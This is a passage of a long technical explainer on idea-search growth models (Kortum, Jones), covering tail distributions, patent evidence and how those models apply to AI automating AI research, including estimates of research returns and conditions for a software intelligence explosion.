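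To prove this, choose x so that a draw exceeds it with probability m/K. K × G(A) is at least m exactly when the best draw is no higher than x, which means that none of the K draws exceeds x. The probability of that is

(1 − m/K)^K

which approaches e^(−m) as K grows.

The record rule gives the average chance of 1/K. Under the theorem, the spread around this average is also the same for every continuous distribution. After 1,000 draws, for example, the chance is higher than three in 1,000 in about 5 percent of cases, because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

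A therefore has to rise just fast enough for G(A) to fall like 1/K. How fast that is depends on the tail. For a Pareto distribution, G(A) is A^(−α). Writing ε for the exponential random variable gives

K × A^(−α) = ε, so A = (K/ε)^(1/α)

The distribution of ε no longer changes, so A grows on average at 1/α times the growth rate of K, which is Kortum's result.

### Combinatorial draws from an exponential tail

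For an exponential distribution, G(x) is e^(−θx), and the same step gives

A = (ln K − ln ε)/θ

As in Evenson and Kislev's model, exponential growth in K therefore produces only linear growth in A. But if K is 2^N, its logarithm is about 0.69 × N, so A is proportional to N and grows at the same percentage rate.

With an average draw of 1:

| Ingredients (N) | Recipes (K) | Expected best | Increase |
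|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 | |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 14.4 | 92% |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 28.3 | 96% |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 56.0 | 98% |

If N grows by 2 percent a year, it takes 35 years to get from one row to the next, and productivity growth approaches 2 percent a year.

In Jones's model, N grows because researchers keep adding ingredients. For each one, they learn the productivity of all the new recipes it makes possible. Leaving out constants,

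growth rate of N = R^λ × N^(−h)

The exponent h, which Jones writes as 1 − φ, measures how much harder adding ingredients becomes as their number rises. If λ and h both equal 1, each researcher adds the same number of ingredients every year. N can then grow at a constant percentage rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing, so long-run growth depends on population growth, as it does in Kortum's model.

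The search distribution never changes. Jones explains that researchers still have to find some recipes before they can try others, because new ideas can be ingredients of later ones. For example, nobody could have invented the smartphone before radio and semiconductors.

### The normal distribution and other thin tails

The exponential distribution belongs to a wider family, the Weibull distributions, for which

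G(x) = e^(−x^w)

A higher w means a thinner tail, and w = 1 is the exponential case. If x has a Weibull distribution, x^w has an exponential one. The highest value of x^w therefore rises with ln K, and A rises with (ln K)^(1/w). Under combinatorial growth,

growth rate of A = (1/w) × growth rate of N

The normal distribution behaves like a Weibull with w = 2, so productivity grows half as fast as N. In a standard normal distribution, one draw in six exceeds 1, but only one in 3.5 million exceeds 5. It takes about 22 ingredients to reach a best draw of 5 and about 77 to reach 10. At higher levels, doubling the best draw takes close to four times as many ingredients.

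Since A is proportional to N^(1/w), the equation for N also yields the idea production function, with

β = w × h

The rough US estimate of β = 3 thus fits three tails equally well: a Pareto tail with an index of 3, a Weibull tail with w = 3 and h = 1, and a normal tail with h = 1.5. Bloom and colleagues' data on research effort and productivity don't show which is right. If the number of draws grows combinatorially, their β isn't a tail index.

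Jones also derives which distributions give steady growth when draws are combinatorial. Let η(x) be the percentage by which G(x) falls when x rises by 1 percent. For a Pareto distribution, η(x) equals α at every x. Growth is steady if and only if η(x) becomes proportional to x^w for some positive w as x increases. The growth rate of A is then the growth rate of N divided by w. The exponential, normal, gamma and logistic distributions meet this condition.

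The result still depends on a power law. Kortum needs the chance of exceeding x to fall as a negative power of x, while Jones needs the negative logarithm of that chance to grow as a power of x. Many more standard distributions meet Jones's condition, but the number of draws has to grow far faster.

### Which tails make growth steady

This table lists search distributions from the thickest tail to the thinnest. The letter c stands for a constant.

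| Search distribution | The best draw rises like | If K grows exponentially | If K = 2^N and N grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-Pareto | e^(K^(1/α)) | growth accelerates without limit | growth accelerates even faster |
| Pareto | K^(1/α) | steady growth | growth accelerates without limit |
| Lognormal | e^(c√(ln K)) | growth rate falls slowly towards zero | growth accelerates without limit |
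| Exponential | ln K | linear rise, so growth rate falls towards zero | steady growth at the growth rate of N |
| Normal | √(ln K) | growth rate falls towards zero | steady growth at half the growth rate of N |
| Gompertz | ln(ln K) | growth rate falls towards zero | linear rise, so growth rate falls towards zero |

The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model lifespans, has a tail so thin that even combinatorial growth in the number of draws cannot keep productivity growing at a steady percentage rate.

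Combinatorial growth with a Pareto tail has the opposite problem, because productivity growth accelerates. If α is 3 and N grows by 2 percent a year, productivity grows by about 5 percent a year when there are 10 ingredients, 10 percent when there are 20 and 20 percent when there are 40. The United States has seen no such acceleration, so Pareto draws and combinatorial growth cannot both describe the past century of US growth.

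A lognormal tail also makes growth accelerate, but more slowly. According to Jones, steady growth from lognormal draws requires K to grow like e^((gt)²), where t is time and g is the growth rate of A. This is faster than exponential but slower than combinatorial growth.

It therefore matters whether productivity or its logarithm is normally distributed. The psychohistory essay defends the normal distribution for productivity by arguing that averages of many random quantities tend to follow it, and that a recipe might work like an average of its ingredients. But if ingredients multiply one another's effects, the same argument applies to the logarithm of productivity, so productivity is lognormal and combinatorial draws make growth explode.

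In a log-Pareto distribution, the logarithm of a draw has a Pareto distribution. Jones shows that with a tail index of 1, this distribution produces exponential growth from a constant number of draws a year, as in Romer's 1990 model. Kortum had found no fixed search distribution that does this because he considered only those for which the best draw settles into a stable distribution after shifting and rescaling. The best log-Pareto draw does so only if one takes its logarithm first. The tail is so thick that one draw in 100 exceeds e^100, a number with 44 digits. Jones offers this case to illustrate the method, not as a realistic model, and notes that it implies far more inequality among firms than there is.

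### Patents and publications

The two models make different predictions about patents. In Kortum's model, the number of new best ideas per good each year equals the growth rate of K, which is constant. The same formula applies to Jones's model, but there

growth rate of K = 0.69 × number of ingredients added per year

Suppose there are 100 ingredients and the number grows by 2 percent a year. Researchers add two ingredients a year, and each good gets about 1.4 new best ideas a year. When there are 200 ingredients, researchers add four a year, and each good gets about 2.8 new best ideas. With an exponential tail, each of these ideas raises productivity by the same absolute amount as before, but by only half the percentage. Steady growth therefore requires an exponentially growing number of valuable ideas.

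Kortum had good reason to expect a constant number of patents, because US inventors received about 40,000 in 1915, 1950 and 1985. But in 2019 they received 186,000, and foreign inventors brought the total to 390,000. Jones considers the total more relevant because a country benefits from ideas invented anywhere. He calculates that if Kortum's model were right, the rise in patents should have come with an eightfold rise in the growth rate.

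One objection is that recent patents are not comparable to older ones, partly because of legal reforms since 1980. Jones accepts that the true number of valuable ideas might be constant, so he looks at other measures, including the breakthrough patents that Bryan Kelly and colleagues identified from patent texts.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough patents | 1950–2002 | 3.9% |
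| Breakthrough patents, excluding computers and electronics | 1950–2002 | 2.0% |
| Patents, weighted average of 129 technology classes | 1950–1990 | 3.6% |
| Academic publications, three databases | 1970–2020 | 3.3% to 4.4% |

Patenting fell in only eight of the 129 technology classes, mostly in industries that were shrinking or moving abroad, such as leather and railways. The class data are useful because they end before most of the surge in patenting that followed the reforms.

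These figures favour Jones's model but don't fit it closely. The number of breakthrough patents rose until the late 1930s, collapsed during the Second World War, stayed roughly level from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Kortum's prediction fits the level period. The later rise coincides with the legal reforms and is too fast for either model, because productivity growth stayed fairly stable. Jones suggests that long delays and measurement problems must be part of the explanation.

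Jones's model also predicts that patents grow at the same rate as N, which is w times as fast as productivity. If TFP grows by 1.3 percent a year, the 3.9 percent growth in breakthrough patents implies that w is 3, which corresponds to a thinner tail than the normal distribution's. Without computers and electronics, w would be about 1.5. Both values are rough because the patent series is so uneven.

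The model can also fit the rise in patents per dollar of research that Fort and colleagues found. As in Kortum's model, each draw has about a 1/K chance of becoming a new best idea, but in this model researchers evaluate more and more draws. Patents per researcher stay constant if λ and h are both 1, and they rise if h is lower.

Fort and colleagues also argue against the objection that patents have changed meaning. If firms had been patenting poorer and poorer ideas, growth in a firm's patents should have become a weaker predictor of its productivity growth, but it has not. This finding is compatible with Jones's model, even though each new patent in that model adds a smaller percentage to productivity. The frontier A is proportional to the cumulative number of patents to the power 1/w, so a 10 percent increase in that number always raises A by the same percentage.

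However, a growing number of small improvements need not mean that the search distribution has a thin tail. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how different the ideas they combine are. Distant combinations fail more often but bring larger gains when they succeed. When rivals innovate faster, a successful firm loses its monopoly sooner, which makes risky combinations less attractive. In the model, automating more research tasks with AI can first push firms towards distant combinations and then, past a threshold, back towards nearby ones. The paper does not test the model against data, but it shows how competition alone could make ideas smaller and more frequent.

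### Can researchers evaluate so many recipes?

Adding one ingredient to a list of 100 creates about 10^30 new recipes. With h equal to 1, a researcher in Jones's model can evaluate them all in the time it once took to evaluate a few. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that the result would fail if each recipe used up real resources. Those resources can grow only exponentially, so K would too, and growth from a thin tail would fade.

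Jones replies that perhaps only good recipes take time to evaluate. Chess grandmasters often find the best move after considering only a tiny share of the possible continuations. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never occur to an inventor. If λ and h are 1, each researcher has to deal with only a constant number of new best ideas a year. If screening recipes gets harder, h is above 1. Jones thinks this could explain why research teams have grown and why patents combine more technologies than they used to.

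Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl are less optimistic. In their model, researchers become less able to search the possible combinations as the number of combinations grows. Technological progress slows as a result, although it never stops.

The comparison with chess also conflicts with the theorem's assumption that draws are independent. A grandmaster can ignore most moves because similar positions tend to have similar values. In Jones's model, a researcher cannot infer one recipe's productivity from another's, and so has no basis for rejecting a recipe untried. Researchers could take such shortcuts only if recipes with shared ingredients had correlated productivities.

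Jones leaves correlated draws to future research but expects the result to hold if the correlation dies off quickly. The result can fail if the correlation is strong. Suppose a recipe's productivity is the average of its ingredients' values. The best recipe then contains only the best ingredient. Researchers could find it by testing N ingredients instead of 2^N recipes, but the frontier would rise only as fast as the best of N draws. With a thin tail and exponential growth in N, productivity growth would fade.

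### How many ingredients a recipe can have

A typical recipe in a cookbook of 2^N recipes contains half of all known ingredients. If recipes could contain at most five ingredients, the number of recipes would grow roughly as N^5. Exponential growth in N would then produce only exponential growth in K, and steady growth would again require a Pareto tail.

*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng 2025) studies 13,786 patented anti-allergic drugs, treating functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a drug acts, as the ingredients. The average drug contained 4.3 different groups in the early 1990s and 5.4 in the late 2000s, out of 1,044 in the whole dataset. Those 1,044 groups can form about 10 trillion sets of five, compared with about 10^314 sets of any size. Drugs are therefore far less complex than the typical recipe in Jones's model, and chemists have practical reasons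 not to put too many groups in one molecule.

Teng does find that combinations matter. Between 1990 and 2010, 79 percent of new drugs combined known groups in a way that was new to the firm (65 percent in a way that was new to the whole market), while 13 percent introduced a new group. The share of drugs with a new group fell from 20 percent to 8 percent over the period. In Teng's growth model, ruling out recombination reduces growth by 80 percent in the short run and eventually stops it, because new groups become ever harder to find.

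However, the data don't show combinatorial growth. Firms introduced fewer new groups each year, and the number of new drugs stayed at about 650 a year. In Jones's model, both numbers should rise exponentially. Anti-allergic drugs are only one small field, and a patented drug need not be better than existing ones, so this is weak evidence about the economy as a whole.

### Shrinking productivity differences and markups

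In Kortum's model, Pareto draws explain growth, why some goods have much more advanced technology than others, and why inventors can charge prices well above cost. Jones shows that the technology gaps and high markups disappear in the long run when ideas are drawn from a thin-tailed distribution.

If draws follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, a good at the 90th percentile of productivity is about 50 percent more productive than one at the 10th when there are 10 ingredients, but only 6 percent more productive when there are 80. If draws follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2, the good at the 90th percentile is 4.7 times as productive, regardless of the number of ingredients. Productivity differences between firms show no sign of vanishing, and Chen's evidence that the tail of the firm size distribution is thickening makes steady convergence harder to believe. Jones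 concludes that if the combinatorial model is right, something other than the distribution of ideas must create these differences.

The best idea's percentage lead over the second best shrinks in the same way. The absolute lead stays at 1 on average, which is about 15 percent of the second best when there are 10 ingredients but less than 2 percent when there are 80. If the percentage lead determines how far an inventor can raise the price above cost, profits fall towards zero and firms lose their reason to do research. Jones proves that a planner would still devote a constant share of workers to research and achieve steady growth. But the model needs another source of profit to explain why firms would do the same.

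## What each tail shape predicts when AI does the research

In this setting, a draw is one change to an AI system that researchers try, such as a new training method. The frontier A is software efficiency, or how much research labour a fixed amount of computing hardware yields. While people do the research, the number of draws depends on how many researchers there are and how many ideas each can try. If AI systems take over the research, A itself determines the number of later draws.

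Kortum wrote about human researchers, so the predictions for the three cases below are new algebra based on Kortum's formula, not published results.

### Humans do the research

With Pareto draws, A is proportional to K^(1/α), where K is the number of draws so far. Hiring and budgets determine how fast K grows, and

growth rate of software efficiency = (1/α) × growth rate of K

If K grows by 40 percent a year, efficiency grows by 20 percent a year when the tail index α is 2 and by 80 percent when it is 0.5. Growth is steady in both cases, so steady progress in AI software is compatible with any tail index, although the index matters a great deal once AI does the research.

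### A one-off tenfold increase in draws

Suppose new AI tools let researchers try ten times as many ideas from one day to the next, after which the number of draws per year keeps growing by 40 percent a year as before. At first K grows ten times as fast, and so does efficiency. But the extra draws soon make up most of K, and its growth rate falls back. If g is the growth rate of draws, then after t years

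K compared with no increase = 10 − 9e^(−gt)

This rises from 1 to 10, so efficiency ends up 10^(1/α) times as high as it would have been. For α = 2 the gain is about 3.2 times:

| Years after the increase | Growth in efficiency per year | Efficiency compared with no increase |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 20% | 1.0 |
| 0 | 200% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 34% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 23% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 20% | 3.1 |

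The gain also amounts to a head start. At 40 percent growth, K takes 5.8 years to increase tenfold, so researchers are eventually 5.8 years ahead of their old path. The head start is equally long for every search distribution, but the tail determines how much progress researchers make in those years. With α = 0.5, A rises 100-fold. With an exponential tail, A rises by 2.3 times the value of an average draw, which is a shrinking percentage of A as A grows.

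However, more AI labour may not mean more draws. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) considers a landscape in which the value of every possible design is an independent random draw, as in Kortum's model. Even the cleverest researcher cannot predict which designs will be good, so progress depends on how many designs can be tested. Cunningham concludes that AI would not help at all in this landscape. This is right if hardware limits the number of tests, but AI labour does add draws if the limit is the time people need to set up tests.

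AI may also be unable to find the best ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging fruit. Such an agent draws ideas from a distribution with an upper limit. The extra draws would speed up progress for a while, but the gain would disappear once people's own discoveries passed that limit.

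### AI does all the research

Now suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware, and the number of draws per month is proportional to A. This assumes that nothing else limits the number of draws. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list several possible limits, including scarce computing power, tasks that resist automation and long training runs. They also point out that, at today's pace of efficiency gains, an automated workforce could grow 100-fold within months or years, while the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

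When A doubles, AI takes twice as many draws per month. But K is proportional to A^α, so the next doubling requires 2^α times as many draws as the last one. It follows that

time for the next doubling = 2^(α − 1) × time for the last doubling

If the first doubling takes 12 months:

| Tail index (α) | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Long-run path of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 | 4.2 | infinite after 41 months |
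| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | exponential |
| 1.5 | 17 months | 24 | 34 | rises like t² |
| 2 | 24 months | 48 | 96 | rises in a straight line |
| 3 | 48 months | 192 | 768 | rises like √t |

The same rule in continuous time is

growth rate of A = constant × A^(1−α)

With α below 1, growth accelerates as A rises. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. With α = 1, growth is exponential. With α above 1, A eventually rises like t^(1/(α−1)), so it keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

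The dividing line is α = 1 because the best of K draws can't exceed the sum of all K, which is on average K times the mean of the search distribution. If the mean is finite, A can grow at most in proportion to K. The number of draws per month is then also at most proportional to K, so K and A grow at most exponentially. No search distribution with a finite mean can therefore produce infinite progress in finite time. A Pareto distribution has a finite mean only if α is above 1. Economists usually assume this, which rules out an explosion in advance.

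But the argument applies only if A is the value of a single best draw. Software efficiency is more like a product of many components, since a better training algorithm and a better fine-tuning method multiply each other's effects. As with the chips that Bloom and colleagues studied, overall efficiency can then have a far lower tail index than the ideas for each component. If efficiency is the product of ten components and ideas for each have a tail index of 5, A is proportional to K^(10/5), or K^2, as it would be with a single component and α = 0.5. Growth would explode even though a typical new best idea improved its component by only 15 percent.

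### The returns to research effort

Research on AI usually describes the threshold in terms of r, or λ/β, the number of doublings of A for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Since β equals α for Pareto draws,

r = λ/α

Chan and colleagues explain that after full automation, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. If AI researchers never duplicate one another's work, λ is 1 and the threshold for α is again 1. If λ is 0.6, perhaps because copies of the same model tend to try the same ideas, α has to be below 0.6 for growth to accelerate. The threshold for r is 1 only if each doubling of A doubles the research labour from the same hardware, because r depends on the unit of progress.

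*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, contains a worked example on each side of the threshold. Both start with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double software efficiency, and each doubling lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one example and 1.5 times as many in the other.

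| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. When the requirement triples while the workforce only doubles, progress slows. In this case r is ln 2/ln 3 = 0.63, which corresponds to Pareto draws with α = 1.58. When the requirement rises by half, r is 1.71 and α is 0.58. The doubling times then add up to 8 months, at which point efficiency would be infinite.

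Developers could also change the threshold by moving AI labour to other work, such as safety research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that moving a constant share only delays an explosion. To prevent one, developers have to move a growing share as AI improves. With r = 2, growth would be exponential rather than explosive if the share left for improving AI fell in proportion to 1/√A. Once A had risen 100-fold, only 10 percent of AI labour would still be improving AI.

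An r below 1 does not mean that automation makes no lasting difference, because hardware also improves. If the amount of hardware grows at a constant rate and α is above 1, the same algebra gives

long-run growth rate of A = growth rate of hardware / (α − 1)

If α = 2 and hardware grows by 40 percent a year, efficiency also grows by 40 percent a year, twice as fast as when human researchers do the work and their draws grow by 40 percent a year.

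This formula takes hardware growth as given, but AI could speed that up too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one research sector helps the others and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.

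### Thinner tails

If the tail is Pareto, r stays constant as A rises. A thinner tail makes r fall, so growth from AI research on fixed hardware eventually fades.

With an exponential tail, growth fades very quickly. Suppose the best idea so far is five times as good as the average draw, and AI takes 12 months to find one that is ten times as good. To get from ten to twenty, it would need about 22,000 times as many total draws while working at most twice as fast as before, which would take more than 10,000 years. A normal tail is thinner still, so growth would fade even faster.

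With a lognormal tail, growth can look explosive for a while. Suppose the logarithm of a draw has a standard deviation of 3, so that about one draw in six is at least 20 times the median. Growth then accelerates until AI has taken about 100 draws and the best idea is around 1,000 times the median draw, after which it slows permanently. An observer who measured r during the first 100 draws and assumed it was constant would predict infinite progress.

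Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the same point about feedback in general. Returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will explode unless one assumes a power law. Values of r from years of steady growth also may not apply to a period of rapid change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring research returns away from steady growth as future work.

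Thin tails have a different effect if each new idea becomes an ingredient in many others. In Jones's combinatorial model, adding one ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so research effort determines the number of ingredients, N, rather than the number of draws. Suppose AI does this research and adds ingredients at a monthly rate proportional to A.

| Search distribution | Draws per month proportional to A | Ingredients added per month proportional to A |
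|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α below 1 | infinite in finite time | infinite in finite time |
| Pareto, α = 1 | exponential growth | infinite in finite time |
| Pareto, α above 1 | growth fades | infinite in finite time |
| Lognormal | growth fades | infinite in finite time |
| Exponential | growth fades | exponential growth |
| Normal | growth fades | A rises in a straight line |

The last column is also algebra, not one of Jones's results. It implies that we can't predict what automated research would do from the tail of the search distribution alone. With an exponential tail, progress almost stops if a unit of research effort evaluates one recipe, but continues exponentially if it evaluates all the recipes that a new ingredient makes possible.

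### Why infinite progress is not a forecast

With α = 0.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the nineteenth doubling would take less than a day. Finding an improvement, building it into a new system and putting that system to work would all have to fit into that time, and into even less time for later doublings.

Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. A model can reach infinity in finite time only if it completes infinitely many cycles, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. If every cycle takes at least a week, only finitely many fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so A remains finite.

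Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the idea production function. If an improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI workforce, infinite progress is impossible for any r. The logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of about r during each delay. With α = 0.5 and a delay of three months, A would be roughly squared every three months, going from 1,000 to a million and then to a trillion.

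Such growth couldn't last either. Forethought expects r to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit of what fixed hardware can do. This means the search distribution has an upper limit, even if it looks like a Pareto distribution at lower values. Nobody knows how far above today's systems that limit is.

Ord suggests that growth could accelerate while automation shortens the generation time, settle into faster exponential growth once that time can't get any shorter, and finally level off. On this view, a Pareto model with α below 1 may describe the acceleration well but be wrong about what follows. With α = 0.5, the model's usable prediction is that the first four doublings take 31 months instead of the 48 they would take at a constant pace. The model also has A becoming infinite 41 months after the start, which only means that something outside the model must slow progress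 before then.

### Chance and the date of an explosion

The formulas so far treat progress as smooth, but a single technology advances in random jumps. A draw beats the current best with probability A^(−α), and AI takes draws at a rate proportional to A. New best ideas therefore arrive at a rate proportional to

A × A^(−α) = A^(1−α)

and each multiplies A by an inventive step that exceeds y with probability y^(−α).

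Li and colleagues study processes of this kind, in which improvements arrive at a rate proportional to A^ε and multiply A by random factors. They show that an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so chance affects only when it happens. They do not discuss Kortum's model, but Pareto draws match one of their cases, for which they know the exact distribution of the explosion time.

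The distribution follows from what happens after one improvement. Let the unit of time be the average wait for the next improvement. A step of size Y multiplies all later waits by U = Y^(−(1−α)), and

chance that U is below u = u^b, where b = α/(1−α)

After the first improvement, the process starts again with every wait multiplied by U. The explosion time T therefore satisfies

T = first wait + U × T′

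where T′ is an independent random time with the same distribution as T.

A Gamma distribution solves this equation. When its shape parameter is a whole number k, it is the distribution of the sum of k independent exponential waits. Multiplying a Gamma variable of shape b + 1 by U gives one of shape b, and adding the first wait, which is exponential, brings the shape back to b + 1. Therefore

shape = b + 1 = α/(1−α) + 1 = 1/(1−α)

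This agrees with Corollary 3.9 of Li and colleagues, in which a step exceeds y with probability y^(−bε) and the explosion time is Gamma distributed with shape b + 1. Pareto draws have ε = 1 − α and bε = α, which again gives b = α/(1−α). The corollary holds even if the average step is infinite, as it is when α is below 1.

The mean of this distribution is 1/(1−α) waits, and its standard deviation is √(1−α) times the mean. If the average wait for the next improvement is six months:

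| Tail index (α) | Shape | Expected time to explosion | Middle 90 percent of outcomes | Standard deviation / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 months | 2 to 28 months | 71% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 30 months | 12 to 55 months | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 60 months | 33 to 94 months | 32% |

A lower tail index brings the explosion sooner on average but makes its date harder to predict. With α = 0.5, the wait for the first improvement accounts for half of the expected time to the explosion, and one lucky draw can make all later waits negligible.

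As the explosion approaches, forecast errors shrink from months to days, but they stay the same size relative to the expected remaining time. After every improvement, the remaining time has the same Gamma distribution as before, measured in units of the new, shorter average wait. With α = 0.5, the standard deviation is still 71 percent of the expected remaining time when only days are left.

These figures assume the forecaster knows α. If instead every value between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely, an explosion is certain in the model, but the expected time until it happens is infinite, because 1/(1−α) grows without limit as α approaches 1. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for improvements of equal size.

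### One component or many

Kortum's model has the same random jumps for each good, but productivity in the whole economy grows smoothly because, as Jones explains, averaging over a continuum of sectors removes the randomness. In any month, some goods improve a lot and most don't improve at all, but the share that improves hardly changes.

AI software would progress smoothly for the same reason if its efficiency were the product of many components that researchers improve independently. The logarithm of A is then the sum of the components' logarithms, and good luck with some offsets bad luck with others. Suppose many separate projects have each taken the same number of draws per component. The three versions below all have r = 2 and the same average growth, but luck makes the projects' results differ much less when there are many components.

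| Components | Tail index of ideas for each | Median improvement to a component | Project at the 90th percentile compared with one at the 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 300% | 480 times as efficient |
| 10 | 5 | 15% | 8 times |
| 100 | 50 | 1.4% | 1.9 times |

With n components and the same r, the standard deviation of the logarithm of A is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of components halves it.

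This smoothing happens because the components multiply. If A were the ordinary average of many technologies with α below 1, the largest would dominate the average, and progress would remain jumpy no matter how many there were. Progress would also be less smooth if one discovery improved many components at once, as a new design for neural networks might.

Li and colleagues calculate how much the size of improvements affects the date of an explosion. For illustration, they set r to about 1.39 and start with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. All improvements within each row are the same size.

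| Effect of each improvement on A | Expected time to explosion | Middle 90 percent of outcomes | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | almost zero |
| Doubles it | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Acceleration is also easier to detect before the explosion when each improvement is small. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement, knows how often improvements arrived at the start, and must distinguish this acceleration from steady exponential growth with at most a 5 percent chance of error. If each improvement raises efficiency by 1 percent, the observer needs 6.6 months on average, which leaves about 10 months before the explosion. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs 17.3 months, which leaves fewer than two.

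## 2024-2026: estimates of the returns to AI software research

When AI systems do all AI research on fixed hardware, progress accelerates only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Full automation has not happened yet, so researchers estimate r using data from years when people wrote the software.

### Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research

When software efficiency A and research effort R both grow at constant rates, the idea production function implies that

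r = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

In computer vision, the field of teaching programs to recognise images, training efficiency doubled every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of authors publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.4 times (13/9) for each doubling in the number of authors.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call this the naive method, and their data on the chess program Stockfish show that it can be far off. Developers propose changes to Stockfish, and a shared platform tests whether each change makes the program stronger, so a test is close to a draw in Kortum's sense. Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests per day by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a naive r of 2.4. When they instead fit the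 whole idea production function to 255 measurements of efficiency, they get a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15).

Dividing the growth rates estimates r correctly only if the research stock has grown as fast as research effort. In a young project, the stock starts near zero and grows much faster than effort. Suppose a project started with no tests and its number of tests per day then rose by 23 percent a year. The total number of tests would grow by 38 percent a year between the end of year 1 and the end of year 11, and r would be about 1.4 instead of 2.4. Using a λ of 0.39 instead of 1 lowers r further, to about 0.75, which is close to the fitted value.

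The low λ fits poorly with a model of independent draws, in which twice as many tests should find improvements twice as fast. In the fitted equation, doubling the tests speeds up progress by only 31 percent. Perhaps developers test their most promising ideas first, so extra tests go to weaker ones. Erdil and colleagues warn that people may work harder on Stockfish when progress looks likely, which would bias the estimate in a direction they cannot determine.

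### Four fields with one data point each

Few other kinds of software have such detailed records. For four more fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, which they combined with the number of authors publishing in each one.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
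| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The initial assumption was that r was equally likely to be above or below 1 and had a 90 percent chance of lying between 0.03 and 37. Updating on the single growth rate available for each field narrowed this range a good deal, but one growth rate is not enough to test whether the equation itself fits.

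Some of the growth rates are also rough. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers combines Moore's law, which has the same doubling time, with a study that found algorithms had helped at least as much as hardware. In reinforcement learning, efficiency means how much practice a program needs, which differs from how many AI researchers a given computer can run.

Epoch AI, where all three worked, gives chess the most weight because the chess data are the best. Chess is the only one of the five fields with a central estimate below 1, although its margin of error includes values above 1.

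### Estimates for language models

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that returns to software research could be high enough for AI progress to accelerate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their range for r as 1 to 4. Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, based on computer vision. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, uses an r of 1.25 from the study by Erdil and colleagues. Several of these numbers are based on the same few measurements, so together they provide less evidence than they appear to.

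In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill applied the same statistical method to language models, using the number of published papers as the measure of research effort. They also made new estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9:

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
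| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and Ho and Whitfill do not trust it much. Papers on language do not include all the research that improved language models. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses connections between layers that researchers had developed for computer vision. If research effort in the wider field grew more slowly than the number of language papers, the true r would be higher. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, and they consider the evidence for this weak.

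### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

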